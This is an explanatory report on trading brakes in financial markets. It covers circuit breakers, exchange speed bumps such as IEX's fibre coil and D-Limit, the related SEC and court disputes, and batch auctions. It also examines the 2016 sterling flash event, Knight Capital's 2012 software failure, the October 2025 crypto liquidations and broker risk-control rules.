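The exchanges introduced the old US breakers in stages, for the S&P 500 in June 2010, for other large companies and some funds that September, and for all remaining stocks in June 2011. Brogaard and Roshak (2016) could therefore compare stocks that had a breaker with stocks that did not yet have one. According to Guillaumie and colleagues, the study found that extreme price moves became rarer and milder, with no sign that traders rushed to get out before a halt. Well-informed traders instead held back some of their orders as the price neared the trigger, since a halt would stop them from profiting from what they knew. Moise and Flaherty report that prices reflected information less well as a result. The comparison isn't perfect, because the stocks that got breakers first were also the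 largest, but it is stronger evidence than any before-and-after study. It suggests that much of a breaker's effect comes from how people trade when no halt occurs.

European exchanges set their own halts, and a pause on one does not bind the others. But Guillaumie and colleagues found that when a stock's main exchange halted it, trading nearly stopped on the other venues, even though they were still open, because investors were waiting for the main exchange's auction to set a price. They call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. New York's slow mode in May 2010, by contrast, sent trading to other venues.

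The difference may arise because US trading systems in 2010 automatically sent orders on to other venues, whereas the European traders chose to wait. Most of the European halts also lasted only about four minutes and took place on ordinary days, when traders lost little by waiting. In a panic, more sellers might have gone to the venues that were still open and found very few buyers there.

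## What does a speed bump slow down, and did it change fast trading?

A speed bump delays orders but doesn't limit their number. Exchanges introduced speed bumps to reduce latency arbitrage, in which a fast trader trades on an out-of-date quote before its owner can update it. The delay at the US exchange IEX probably protects some slower investors. Other designs have had different effects, and one in Canada may have made trading more expensive on competing exchanges.

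Individual cases of latency arbitrage cost little, but they are common. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) cites research by Aquilina and colleagues on the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. They found that races between fast traders account for 22 percent of trading in those shares and add 0.0042 percent to the cost of a trade, or 42 pence on £10,000. Market makers who expect to lose such races quote worse prices to everyone. According to Aquilina and colleagues, the gap between buying and selling prices that investors actually pay would be 17 percent smaller without the races.

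### A race at IEX

IEX delays traders' orders and cancellations by sending them through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre. Light takes about 300 microseconds to travel through the coil, and the rest of the route brings the delay to 350 microseconds. In *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the federal judge Rosenbaum (2026) describes the coil as one half of a two-part system. The other half is software that uses undelayed price data from other exchanges to update prices on IEX while orders and cancellations are still in the coil.

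IEX built the system around pegged orders, whose prices follow the best bid or offer on any US exchange. IEX's computers update these prices, so the owner of a pegged order doesn't have to send a message through the coil.

Suppose a pension fund has a hidden pegged order on IEX to buy 1,000 shares at the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. The best bid is $50.00 and the best offer is $50.02, so the fund's order stands at $50.01. The price on another exchange then drops to $49.90 bid and $49.92 offered. If a fast trader can sell 1,000 shares to the fund at $50.01 and buy them back at $49.92, the trader makes $90 at the fund's expense.

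The table gives an illustrative timeline in microseconds. Real signals take 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, according to Rosenbaum.

| Event | Without the coil | With the coil |
|---|---|---|
| The price falls on another exchange | 0 | 0 |
| IEX reprices the fund's order to $49.91 | 320 | 320 |
| The fast trader's sell order reaches the order book | 210 | 560 |
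| A slower market maker's cancellation reaches the order book | 240 | 590 |

Without the coil, the fast trader's order arrives 110 microseconds before IEX has repriced the fund's order, and the fund overpays. The coil makes the trader's order arrive 240 microseconds after the repricing, when nobody is willing to pay $50.01. Such a short delay can work because it only has to exceed the fast trader's lead over IEX's own price data.

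### Orders at a fixed price

As the last row of the table shows, the coil doesn't protect an ordinary fixed-price bid from a faster trader. Suppose a market maker has posted a bid on IEX at $50.00. After the price falls, the market maker sends a cancellation, but the coil delays it by the same amount as the fast trader's order. The cancellation still arrives 30 microseconds after the order, as it would have without the coil.

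The SEC acknowledged in a 2020 Federal Register order that the coil alone did not help fixed-price orders, whether hidden or displayed. This was a serious limitation, because displayed orders show other investors what price they can get. About 80 percent of IEX's trading was in hidden orders, according to *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017).

In 2020 the SEC approved IEX's answer, a new order type called D-Limit. IEX applies a published formula to quotes on other exchanges to estimate whether the best bid is about to fall or the best offer is about to rise. If the formula signals that a bid of $50.00 is about to fall, IEX moves any D-Limit buy order at that price down to $49.99. The signal lasts at most two milliseconds. Even if it was a false alarm, the order stays at $49.99 and joins the back of the queue at that price, so its owner misses some trades in exchange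 for the protection.

To show that traders were targeting these moments, IEX reported that the signal was on for an average of 1.64 seconds per stock per day, or 0.007 percent of trading hours. In that time it received 33.7 percent of all orders to trade immediately. These figures somewhat exaggerate the concentration, because the average counts quiet stocks as much as busy ones. Weighted by trading volume, the signal was on for 0.025 percent of the day. Even by that measure, such orders arrived more than 1,300 times as often while the signal was on as they would have if traders had spread them evenly over the day.

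Citadel Securities, a large market maker and high-frequency trader, objected that this proved nothing about latency arbitrage, because the orders might come from ordinary investors or from brokers splitting one large order across several exchanges at once. Suppose a broker sells 5,000 shares this way. The first pieces use up the bids on other exchanges, which turns on IEX's signal while the last piece is still in the coil. When that piece arrives, the bid is a cent lower, even though the seller was not exploiting an out-of-date quote.

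The concentration of orders doesn't distinguish such a seller from an arbitrageur, because orders from both arrive when prices are moving. IEX also sorted its customers by type and found that firms trading their own money were more likely to trade against its standing orders when the signal was on, whereas brokers acting for clients were more likely to do so during the rest of the day. This supports IEX's explanation, although IEX assigned the firms to these groups itself. D-Limit probably stops a good deal of latency arbitrage but makes it somewhat harder for large investors to trade across many exchanges at once.

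### Delays that apply only to some traders

An exchange can help fixed-price orders more directly by letting their owners cancel them without delay. In the example, the market maker's cancellation would then arrive at 240 microseconds and the fast trader's order at 560. Economists call a speed bump asymmetric when it slows traders who accept quotes but not those who post them.

The table draws on a list of speed bumps in Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*.

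| Exchange | Start | Who waits | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX (US) | 2013 | Everyone | 350 microseconds |
| TSX Alpha (Canada) | 2015 | Those who accept quotes | 1 to 3 milliseconds, at random |
| NYSE American (US) | 2017 | Everyone | 350 microseconds |
| Eurex (Germany) | 2019 | Those who accept quotes | 1 or 3 milliseconds |

A random delay gives traders a reason to send the same order several times. Suppose each order waits one, two or three milliseconds with equal probability. A trader who sends one order has a one in three chance of the shortest wait. Sending five copies raises the chance that at least one gets it to 87 percent. The trader recovers much of the speed advantage, and the exchange has to handle more messages.

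Random delays also make it harder to trade on several exchanges at once. IEX's delay is fixed at 350 microseconds, so a broker can send its IEX order that much earlier and have all its orders arrive together. If the delay were random, the broker wouldn't know how early to send the order.

From September 21, 2015, TSX Alpha delayed orders by a random amount of time, but traders could pay a higher fee to post and cancel quotes without waiting. Each of these orders had to meet a minimum size, typically 500 or 700 shares. Suppose a fund wants to buy 3,000 shares at $20.00, and Alpha and two other exchanges each show 1,000 for sale. The fund sends an order to each exchange at the same moment. The orders on the other two exchanges trade immediately, and a fast market maker on Alpha sees those trades while the third order is still waiting. The market maker cancels its offer and posts a new one at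 $20.01. The fund then pays $10 more for the last 1,000 shares or gives up on them.

In trading records, Chen and colleagues found that once orders started arriving on any exchange, about two thirds of the shares on display at Alpha disappeared without trading, compared with 15 percent before the change. Trading by institutions on Alpha fell by half, while small orders with little effect on the price more than doubled. Fast market makers there earned over a cent more per share.

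Market makers on other exchanges received more of the large orders, which tend to move the price against whoever fills them. Their losses from these price moves rose by 0.3 cents a share. Across the whole market, the gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 0.2 cents.

Alpha also changed its fees the same day, which could have produced some of these effects, so Chen and colleagues compared it with CX2, a Canadian exchange with the same type of fees but no delay. They found that fast market makers profited more on Alpha, which is good evidence that the delay helped them. Whether it harmed the rest of the market is less certain. According to Khapko and Zoican, Anderson and colleagues studied the same change and found no effect on liquidity across the market. They also found that frequent users of Alpha had more of their orders filled.

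Eurex, a German derivatives exchange, got a better result with a fixed delay. In June 2019 it began imposing a three-millisecond delay on orders that would otherwise trade immediately in options on French shares, which give their owner the right to buy or sell the shares at a set price. Le Moign compared these options on Eurex with options on Euronext, a rival exchange with no delay, from five months before the change to seven months after. The quoted gap between buying and selling prices on Eurex narrowed by 15.9 percent relative to Euronext, while trading volume fell by 5.1 percent. The gap that traders actually paid narrowed by only 0.6 percent.

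Le Moign's more detailed results raise doubts about the cause. For options that traded only on Eurex, high-frequency trading fell but prices and order sizes did not improve, even though market makers there had gained the same protection. For options available on both exchanges, quotes improved on Euronext too. Le Moign suggests that traders who left Eurex made Euronext more competitive. This makes Euronext a poor comparison group, so the 15.9 percent does not reliably measure the delay's effect. By February 2022, Eurex had extended the delay to all its options on shares and indexes, which suggests it was satisfied with the results.

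### What changed when IEX became an exchange

The best evidence on IEX comes from 2016, when it changed from a private trading venue into a full stock exchange. It moved stocks to the new exchange in stages, alphabetically by trading symbol. A symbol's first letter has little to do with how the shares trade, so Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, could compare stocks that had already moved with those still waiting. Hu worked in the SEC's economics division at the time, according to Markets Media's *SEC’s Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality* (2018).

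Hu found that trading costs fell on average, and fell most for stocks that had already traded heavily on IEX. Le Moign estimates the reduction at 1.8 to 2.9 hundredths of a percent of the share price, about 3 percent of the gap between buying and selling prices. Market makers also lost less to better-informed traders, which is consistent with fewer of them trading at out-of-date prices.

Prices reflected new information more quickly on average. But for stocks that traded heavily on IEX, past price changes became a better guide to future ones, which can mean that prices were taking longer to adjust.

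The study doesn't isolate the effect of the coil. IEX had used the same delay as a private venue since 2013, but in 2016 other exchanges began having to respect its displayed prices. Hu suggests that some of the benefit may have come from this change in how large orders moved between exchanges. The study is therefore weaker evidence that the delay itself reduced trading costs than that a delayed exchange can join the national market without making it worse.

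A comparison with NYSE American also suggests that the delay alone was not enough. The New York Stock Exchange had opposed IEX's speed bump but then introduced its own at NYSE American, a smaller exchange it runs. In *Essays on the U.S. Equity Speed Bump and National Market System*, Zhu found that liquidity improved at IEX and fast traders picked off fewer out-of-date quotes, with no drop in overall trading. The effects were larger for volatile stocks and on exchanges close to IEX. At NYSE American, Zhu found no significant change, and the main beneficiaries were the market makers the exchange had appointed to support particular stocks.

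Location may explain part of the difference. IEX had warned that its design might not work at NYSE American because the two exchanges' computers are in different places. A delay long enough to offset a fast trader's lead at one exchange can be too short at another. But the exchanges also had different order types and customers, and comparing only two exchanges can't show which of these differences mattered.

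Zhu also tested the opposite change, in which two other New York exchanges moved to a faster trading system. Liquidity and price accuracy did not improve noticeably, and high-frequency trading rose slightly. At these speeds, investors seem to gain little from a faster exchange, so a short delay should do them little harm.

### Do delays reduce spending on speed?

Trading firms don't publish what they spend on faster connections, so Khapko and Zoican ran a small laboratory market at the University of Toronto in September 2019, with 56 undergraduates as traders. The students competed in groups of three over 32 rounds. Before each round they received 10 or 20 coins, which they could keep or spend on speed. An out-of-date quote then appeared, and the first student to reach it won 100 coins, unless the computer acting as market maker cancelled it first.

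Their choice is clearest in the version where spending all the coins cut a trader's average time from 5 seconds to 1.25. The market maker averaged 5 seconds. Arrival times were random, and each competitor's chance of being first was proportional to its speed. The table shows one student's chance of winning without a speed bump.

| | Student spends nothing | Student spends everything |
|---|---|---|
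| The other two spend nothing | 25 percent | 57 percent |
| The other two spend everything | 10 percent | 31 percent |

Each student has 10 coins and gains by spending them on speed, whatever the others do. Speed raises a student's chance of winning by 32 percentage points if the others don't buy it and by 21 if they do, which is worth at least 21 coins. But if all three students buy speed, each can expect to win about 31 coins, or 21 after subtracting the 10 spent. If none of them buys it, each can expect to win 25 and keeps the 10, for a total of 35. This is the arms race that critics of high-frequency trading describe, in which each trader's spending mostly cancels out the others'.

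A delay that applies to everyone, including the market maker, changes none of these chances. A two-second delay for the students alone lets the market maker cancel the quote about a third of the time before any of them can reach it, so all their chances shrink by a third. Buying speed when the others do is then worth 14 coins instead of 21, still more than the 10 it costs. If speed cost 20 coins, the delay would make it no longer worth buying.

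The students' behavior roughly matched this arithmetic. Without a speed bump, they spent 75 percent of their coins on speed. An equal delay for everyone had little effect, while an asymmetric delay cut spending by 20 percent. Making the asymmetric delay two seconds longer cut spending by a further 8 percent. No delay in the experiment came close to ending the race, because traders still had to outrun one another. Spending did not differ significantly between random and fixed delays, although theory had suggested that random delays might encourage more of it.

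Professional firms may respond less than the students did. A firm can use the same fast connection on many exchanges, so a delay on one removes only part of the connection's value. Firms can also look for ways around a delay. Zhu cites Brown and Yang's study of the betting exchange Betfair, where a delay protected slower customers but fast ones developed strategies to get around it.

### The legal disputes

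The order protection rule bars a US stock exchange from carrying out a trade at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, but it covers only prices that traders can reach immediately. IEX's application to become an exchange raised the question of whether the rule should cover prices that traders could reach only after a delay. CFA Institute (2016), an association of investment professionals, argued that existing rules prohibited programmed delays and that IEX's delay would make it harder to tell what the best price was.

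In June 2016 the SEC decided that "immediate" allows a delay too small to matter, and its staff set the guideline at less than one millisecond. Other exchanges therefore had to respect IEX's prices. The SEC still has to review each short delay an exchange wants to add, as the National Law Review noted.

In February 2020 the SEC rejected an asymmetric delay proposed by Cboe EDGA, another US exchange. EDGA wanted to impose a four-millisecond delay on orders that accept quotes, while letting market makers cancel their quotes immediately. According to Zhu, the SEC called the plan discriminatory and found too little evidence that it would benefit the market.

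Six months later, the SEC approved IEX's D-Limit order, which also helps protect posted orders from fast traders but is useful to more firms. Only a firm with its own fast data and computers could have used EDGA's four milliseconds to cancel a quote. IEX protects the orders itself, using a published formula, so a pension fund can have the same protection as a market maker. Citadel Securities sued over D-Limit and lost in a federal appeals court in Washington in 2022.

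The dispute then moved to options. In January 2025, IEX proposed an options exchange with the same 350-microsecond delay, and the SEC approved it that September. When a stock's price changes, a market maker may have to update its quotes on hundreds or thousands of options on that stock. US exchanges list about 1.5 million options but only around 11,000 stocks and funds, according to Rosenbaum. Market makers can choose to have the exchange cancel or reprice their quotes when IEX's software detects a harmful price change.

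This protection is narrower than D-Limit because only market makers can use it. Citadel Securities challenged the approval. At a hearing in April 2026, its lawyer argued that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants", according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). Citadel also argued that the SEC should have counted how many orders the software would affect, not how much of the day it would be active. IEX had estimated that it would be active for well under 0.001 percent of the day on average, though this could reach 0.2 percent for some options.

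The court rejected the challenge on May 29, 2026. Five market makers had told the SEC in letters that latency arbitrage was a costly problem in options, and one firm reported spending at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses from it. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) notes that these firms were smaller rivals of Citadel Securities and stood to benefit from the rule.

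The ruling settles the legal question more than the economic one. The judges asked only whether a reasonable person could accept the SEC's evidence, and they had no trading records to examine because the new exchange had not opened. OPRA (2026), which distributes US options prices, announced that trading would start on October 2, 2026. IEX's *Trading Hours and Holidays* gives a tentative schedule for adding options in six stages through October 30. Records from those stages could show whether options quotes improve, as records from the alphabetical move did for stocks.

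The 2016 dispute may lose much of its importance for stocks. Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule* reports that the SEC has proposed abolishing the order protection rule. SEC chairman Paul Atkins called the rule "a grave misstep". Without it, other exchanges would not have to respect IEX's prices, and brokers could decide for themselves whether a delayed quote was worth the wait.

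### Why a speed bump is not a brake on a cascade

A speed bump changes who wins a race for a quote, but not how much anyone can trade. Suppose a program sells 100 shares every millisecond. IEX's coil delays each order by 350 microseconds, but 100 shares still arrive every millisecond. An exchange that wants to limit how much firms trade needs to cap the number of messages each firm may send.

A delay can slow a cascade only when each sale waits for the result of the previous one. If computers react to one another within 100 microseconds, IEX's delay cuts their pace from 10,000 rounds a second to about 2,200, which is too fast for a person to intervene. IEX handles only about 3 percent of US stock trading, so most of the selling would happen elsewhere without any delay.

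The improvement in quotes at Eurex is some evidence that protected market makers keep more offers in the order book, which would help to absorb a cascade. But the same protection lets them withdraw faster when prices start to fall. On Alpha, most displayed shares disappeared as soon as a large order started trading elsewhere. IEX's D-Limit buy orders also move to lower prices as the market weakens, so they are least likely to absorb heavy selling.

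The best evidence that a delay can prevent sudden price drops comes from a Nasdaq order type with a half-second wait, more than 1,400 times as long as IEX's. Zhu reports that Gonçalves, Kräussl and Levin found fewer very small crashes after Nasdaq introduced it. Investors choose whether to use these orders, which trade only with one another, at the midpoint between the best bid and offer. The drop in crashes may therefore have come more from bringing patient buyers and sellers together than from slowing anyone down.

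### Batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough remedy in 2015. An exchange would hold auctions at short intervals all day, like the ones that reopen trading after a halt, instead of matching orders one at a time as they arrive. Orders would gain no advantage from arriving first within an interval.

In the IEX example, the fast trader reached a market maker's fixed-price bid 30 microseconds before the cancellation did. If the exchange instead held an auction every 100 milliseconds, the cancellation would almost always arrive in time. The trader's lead would matter only if an auction fell within those 30 microseconds, which has a probability of 0.03 percent.

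Auctions would also change the outcome when a market maker fails to cancel an outdated quote. Suppose its bid is still $50.00 when the stock is worth $49.92, and several fast traders want to sell to it. In continuous trading, the first to arrive sells at $50.00. In an auction, the traders have to undercut one another, so the price falls towards $49.92 and the market maker loses much less. Firms would then compete on price, and being a few microseconds faster would be worth very little.

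Khapko and Zoican report that a laboratory experiment by Aldrich and López Vargas found better liquidity with frequent auctions than with continuous trading. Khapko and Zoican also note that auctions would require exchanges to overhaul their trading systems, while a speed bump is a small addition to an existing system. If only one exchange switched to auctions, it would also need traders to accept waiting for its auctions while prices kept changing on other exchanges.

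Frequent auctions would limit the speed of a cascade, but it could still be very fast. If each round of forced selling had to wait for the next auction, six rounds would take at least half a second at 100-millisecond intervals. Buyers' computers would have a chance to respond at each auction, but at that pace the cascade would be over before any person knew that prices were falling.

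## Where did automated trading get past the brakes, and what was added at the firms?

Automated trading has got past price-triggered brakes when a brake covered only one venue, when a faulty program did its damage without moving prices far enough to trigger one, and when venues had no common brake. Regulators in the United States and the European Union also require controls on trading firms, which limit the orders a firm can send to the market regardless of how prices are moving. Some of these controls can act in a fraction of a second, but the public evidence on how well they work comes mostly from cases in which they failed.

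### The fall of sterling on October 7, 2016

Shortly after midnight in London on October 7, 2016, the pound fell about 9 percent against the dollar in less than 40 seconds, then regained most of the loss within ten minutes. CME, the Chicago exchange whose five-second pause came just before prices recovered in May 2010, paused trading in sterling futures during the fall, but trading in the currency itself continued.

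Currencies have no central exchange. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reported in *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017) that banks and trading firms used 60 or 70 electronic platforms for spot trading, in which currencies change hands almost immediately. CME handled an estimated 5 to 10 percent of sterling trading. Two of the main spot platforms, EBS and Thomson Reuters Matching, had no circuit breakers, and no rule required them.

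| Time in London | Sterling futures at CME | Spot price on Thomson Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | Open | $1.2600 |
| 00:07:15 | A ten-second pause begins | $1.24 |
| 00:07:34 | Stuck at the daily limit of $1.2217 since 00:07:29 | $1.20 |
| 00:07:41 | Stuck at the limit | $1.1491, the lowest price |
| 00:08 to 00:09 | Stuck at the limit | $1.20 to $1.22 |

CME stopped futures trading again for two minutes at 00:09:29 and for ten seconds at 00:11:57. In the roughly five minutes from the start of the first pause to the end of the last, the futures market was closed or stuck at its limit for all but about half a minute.

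This mattered to spot trading because some market makers use the futures price as a guide to the pound's value, and sell futures to offset pounds they have just bought. Suppose a firm buys £5 million at $1.2390 and normally sells futures at $1.2395 a moment later, earning $2,500. If the futures market pauses, the firm has to keep the pounds. If the price drops to $1.20 before it can sell them, it loses $195,000. A firm facing that risk will bid much less or stop bidding.

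In *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018) used a model based on earlier sterling trading to estimate that the sell orders should have lowered the pound by 1.03 to 2.87 percent. The drop of 1.8 percent in the first 15 seconds was within that range, but the whole fall was several times larger. Something besides the amount of selling therefore seems to have driven the pound down from about 00:07:15, when CME paused trading.

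The timing alone doesn't show that the pause was to blame. As in May 2010, prices were already moving very fast when it began, and banks had a separate reason to sell at that point. To offset the risk on their currency option positions, many had to sell pounds as the price fell. UK supervisory data show that the greatest pressure to sell came as the pound dropped through $1.24, the price at which the pause began. BIS estimates that options hedging and clients' standing orders could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion during the fall. Trading on CME and Thomson Reuters in the surrounding ten minutes came to just over £2 billion.

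BIS concluded that the halts may have made spot trading more disorderly, but that nobody could separate their effect from the effect of sterling's preceding fall. It also describes a similar episode in October 2014, when the price of US government bonds jumped and then fell back. CME's bond futures traded without a halt, and prices showed very few gaps. This is consistent with halts in futures doing harm, but the bond episode came at a busy time of day, while sterling fell at one of the quietest.

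The pause did not stop the fall, whether or not it made things worse. The pound lost another 7 percent in the 26 seconds after the pause began. Unlike the 2010 pause in the E-mini, this one applied to perhaps a tenth of trading. In 2010, orders had to leave the New York Stock Exchange when it slowed down, but in 2016 most of the selling was already on other venues, and the pause probably drove away some of the buyers there.

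### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital, a brokerage and trading firm, accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US shares. On August 1, 2012, a fault in its software sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

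The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the program might send ten orders of 100 each. An old function in the program, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, used a counter to detect when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without checking whether the old function still worked.

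In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran the program. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, which Knight meant to delete. When customers' orders arrived on August 1, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran the old function, which no longer had a counter to stop it, so it kept sending orders for customers who already had all their shares.

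When 212 customer orders set off the fault, the servers turned them into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight employees 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and employees generally did not read them. After the market opened, managers saw large positions building up and could not tell where they came from. Technicians tried to fix the program while it was still connected to the exchanges. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which spread the fault to those servers.

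The exchanges' brakes did little to stop this. The single-stock breakers of the time triggered only when a price moved 10 percent within five minutes, and they were off for the first 15 of Knight's 45 minutes. Knight's unwanted positions averaged about $43 million per stock across 154 stocks, and that much of a large company's stock can be traded over 45 minutes without moving the price 10 percent.

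The SEC identified 37 stocks that moved more than 10 percent while Knight made up over half of the trading. Even these would not necessarily have triggered a pause, because a stock can move that far over 45 minutes without doing so in any five-minute period. Schapiro, then SEC chairman, said that some stocks did pause, in a statement reprinted by the law firm CMS (2012). The New York Stock Exchange said its breakers had operated normally, as City AM reported in *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Knight could lose as much as it did even with working breakers, because they measured prices and the fault was in the number of orders.

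The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, among them Wizzard Software, which had risen from $3.50 to $14.76. Daily Maverick reports that a trade had to be at least 30 percent away from the stock's opening price to be cancelled. Knight had to honour the rest. Unlike in the crash of 2010, the exchanges had written their cancellation rules in advance, so firms that had traded with Knight could work out which trades would stand.

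### The crypto liquidations of October 10, 2025

On October 10, 2025, President Trump announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices fell. Bitcoin dropped more than 14 percent from that day's high, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*, and one smaller coin briefly fell from $4 to a tenth of a cent on the exchange Binance. Crypto trades day and night without the automatic halts that stock exchanges use, as FTI Consulting notes in *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025).

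Much of the trading was in perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and have no end date. Traders put up only part of the money for a position. If a trader deposits $1,000 and takes a $10,000 position in a coin, a 10 percent fall would use up the whole deposit, so the exchange's software sells the position before the loss gets that far. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains that exchanges rely on these forced sales, called liquidations, to stay solvent.

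If the price falls too fast, the exchange sells too late for the deposit to cover the loss. Suppose it gets only $8,500 for the $10,000 position. The loss is $1,500, $500 more than the deposit. An exchange usually has a backstop, such as a fund, to take over such positions. If that is not enough, it uses auto-deleveraging, which means closing the positions of traders who had bet on a fall, at a price worse for them than the market's. In this example, one of them would have to buy back at $9,000 instead of $8,500 and give up $500 of profit.

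Hyperliquid, an exchange that records every trade on a public blockchain, closed about $2.05 billion of positions in this way on October 10, mostly within five minutes, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) puts the shortfall at $304.5 million and the profits that other traders gave up at $704.6 million, more than twice as much. These traders had correctly bet that the market would fall. Some may have done so only to offset the risk of coins they held, in which case the exchange removed their protection during the crash.

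Each round of forced sales may have set off little further selling, even though the episode looks like a cascade. In *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, Garcia Seuma (2026) estimated from Hyperliquid's records that each dollar of forced sales caused only about 10 to 20 cents of further selling. At that rate, the chain adds no more than a quarter to the original selling. In the earlier stock example, by comparison, each fall was 0.8 times the size of the one before.

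This is partly because the exchange's backstop took 63 percent of the forced sales off the order book, where they would have pushed the price down further. The estimate comes from a single-author preprint and covers one exchange. It excludes any forced sales on Binance caused by sales on Hyperliquid lowering prices there, so the effect across the market was probably stronger.

An exchange that paused alone would have risked losses it could have avoided by selling immediately. Suppose it stops trading when the $10,000 position is down 8 percent, and the price elsewhere is down 15 percent by the time it reopens. The $1,000 deposit would have covered the loss when the pause began, but is now $500 short. If all the exchanges paused together, none would face falling prices elsewhere, but they have no common rule or authority to arrange this.

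#### How large were the liquidations?

The most widely quoted total comes from the data company CoinGlass. According to ForkLog, CoinGlass counted $19.1 billion in liquidations affecting more than 1.6 million traders and said the true figure was "likely much higher". CryptoSlate's *Weekend ‘Crypto Black Friday’ liquidation cascade* attributes more than $10 billion to Hyperliquid and about $2.4 billion to Binance.

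Amberdata, another data company, counted $9.89 billion over 14 hours, including $6.93 billion in 40 minutes. Its total for the whole market is lower than CryptoSlate's figure for Hyperliquid alone, so the two figures must measure different things.

Most of the dispute concerns Binance. Yan, a co-founder of Hyperliquid, pointed out that Binance's public data feed shows at most one liquidation per second, even when thousands take place. He said the true volume at such moments could be up to 100 times the reported volume. Yan runs a competing exchange, but he was citing Binance's own documentation. According to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026), researchers cannot settle the matter because Binance's records, unlike Hyperliquid's, do not let them check each forced closure. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) reports that Binance has also stopped providing its files of individual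 liquidations.

CryptoSlate quotes an estimate that about $65 billion of open futures positions disappeared during the crash. This is a rough ceiling on liquidations because it includes positions that traders closed by choice. If Binance's $2.4 billion were too low by a factor of 100 for the whole day, its liquidations alone would come to $240 billion, nearly four times the ceiling, so Yan's factor can apply only to short bursts. Total liquidations were probably more than $19 billion and well below $65 billion, and nobody outside the exchanges can narrow that range much further.

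### Controls on the trader instead of the price

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It applies to brokers that connect directly to an exchange, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. Their systems must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, as well as mistaken orders, such as apparent duplicates and orders that are too large or too far from the market price. The broker chooses the limits, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

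The European Union's rules are in two sets of technical standards. RTS 6 requires firms that trade by computer program to have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their open orders on every venue. RTS 7 requires trading venues to limit how many orders each member can send per second.

| Control | Who holds it | What it measures | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits under the Market Access Rule | The broker | The price, size and repetition of orders, and the total money at risk | Before an order leaves the firm |
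| Kill function under RTS 6 | The trading firm | Nothing: the firm has to decide when to use it | Immediately after that decision |
| Order throttle under RTS 7 | The venue | Orders per second from each member | As soon as the member exceeds the cap |

Knight's case shows how much difference an automatic limit can make. The firm put its unexplained positions in a separate account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders, and the monitoring screen did not display the limit. Knight added about $2.5 million a second to its unwanted positions on average, and at that pace it would have passed the limit within the first second.

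A $2 million limit might have been too strict, because the account also held positions left over from ordinary business, and a false halt would have interrupted service to customers. A $200 million limit would still have stopped the program in less than 90 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $14 million with that limit instead of $460 million.

A kill function would have helped Knight only if someone had used it. The firm had no written instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians kept looking for the cause while the orders went out. If the losses built up evenly, each minute of delay cost about $10 million. A kill function also cannot reverse completed trades. Knight's orders were being filled almost as fast as the program sent them, so cancelling the open ones would have achieved little unless the firm also blocked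 new ones.

### Do these controls work?

The Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight's software failed. In a 2011 review, Knight's compliance department concluded that the firm's controls met the rule, but it did not consider what would happen if the program that sent the orders malfunctioned. Knight had checks on orders before they reached that program, but none that compared the orders leaving it with those that had entered.

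Knight had also received a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to set its prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that system but did not check others for similar weaknesses. Rules that let each firm design its own controls generally have this problem, since a firm will mostly guard against failures it has already thought of. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). Its later trading loss was much larger than the penalty and was probably the stronger warning to other firms.

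Citigroup's error of May 2022 shows the weakness of controls that only warn. A trader in London, trying to sell a basket of shares, entered a far larger order than intended. The bank's systems blocked part of the order, but a trading program began selling the rest on European exchanges before the trader cancelled it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank. They found that the bank had no limit that would have rejected the whole order, and that the trader could dismiss the on-screen warnings without reading them all.

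These cases can't show how often the controls succeed, because a mistaken order that a limit blocks never reaches the market, and the firm has no reason to announce it. A fair test would need firms' internal records of blocked orders, including how many were legitimate.

There is better evidence that the controls have the side effect of limiting market makers' buying when prices fall. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the New York Stock Exchange, drew on interviews about the turbulent morning of August 24, 2015. Many market makers said they wanted to buy more as prices fell but could not, and one reason they gave was the automatic risk limits that the Market Access Rule requires. They also mentioned price bands, restrictions on short sales and uncertainty about cancelled trades, so it is unclear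 how much the risk limits contributed. Trading firms also have an interest in blaming regulation for their own caution.

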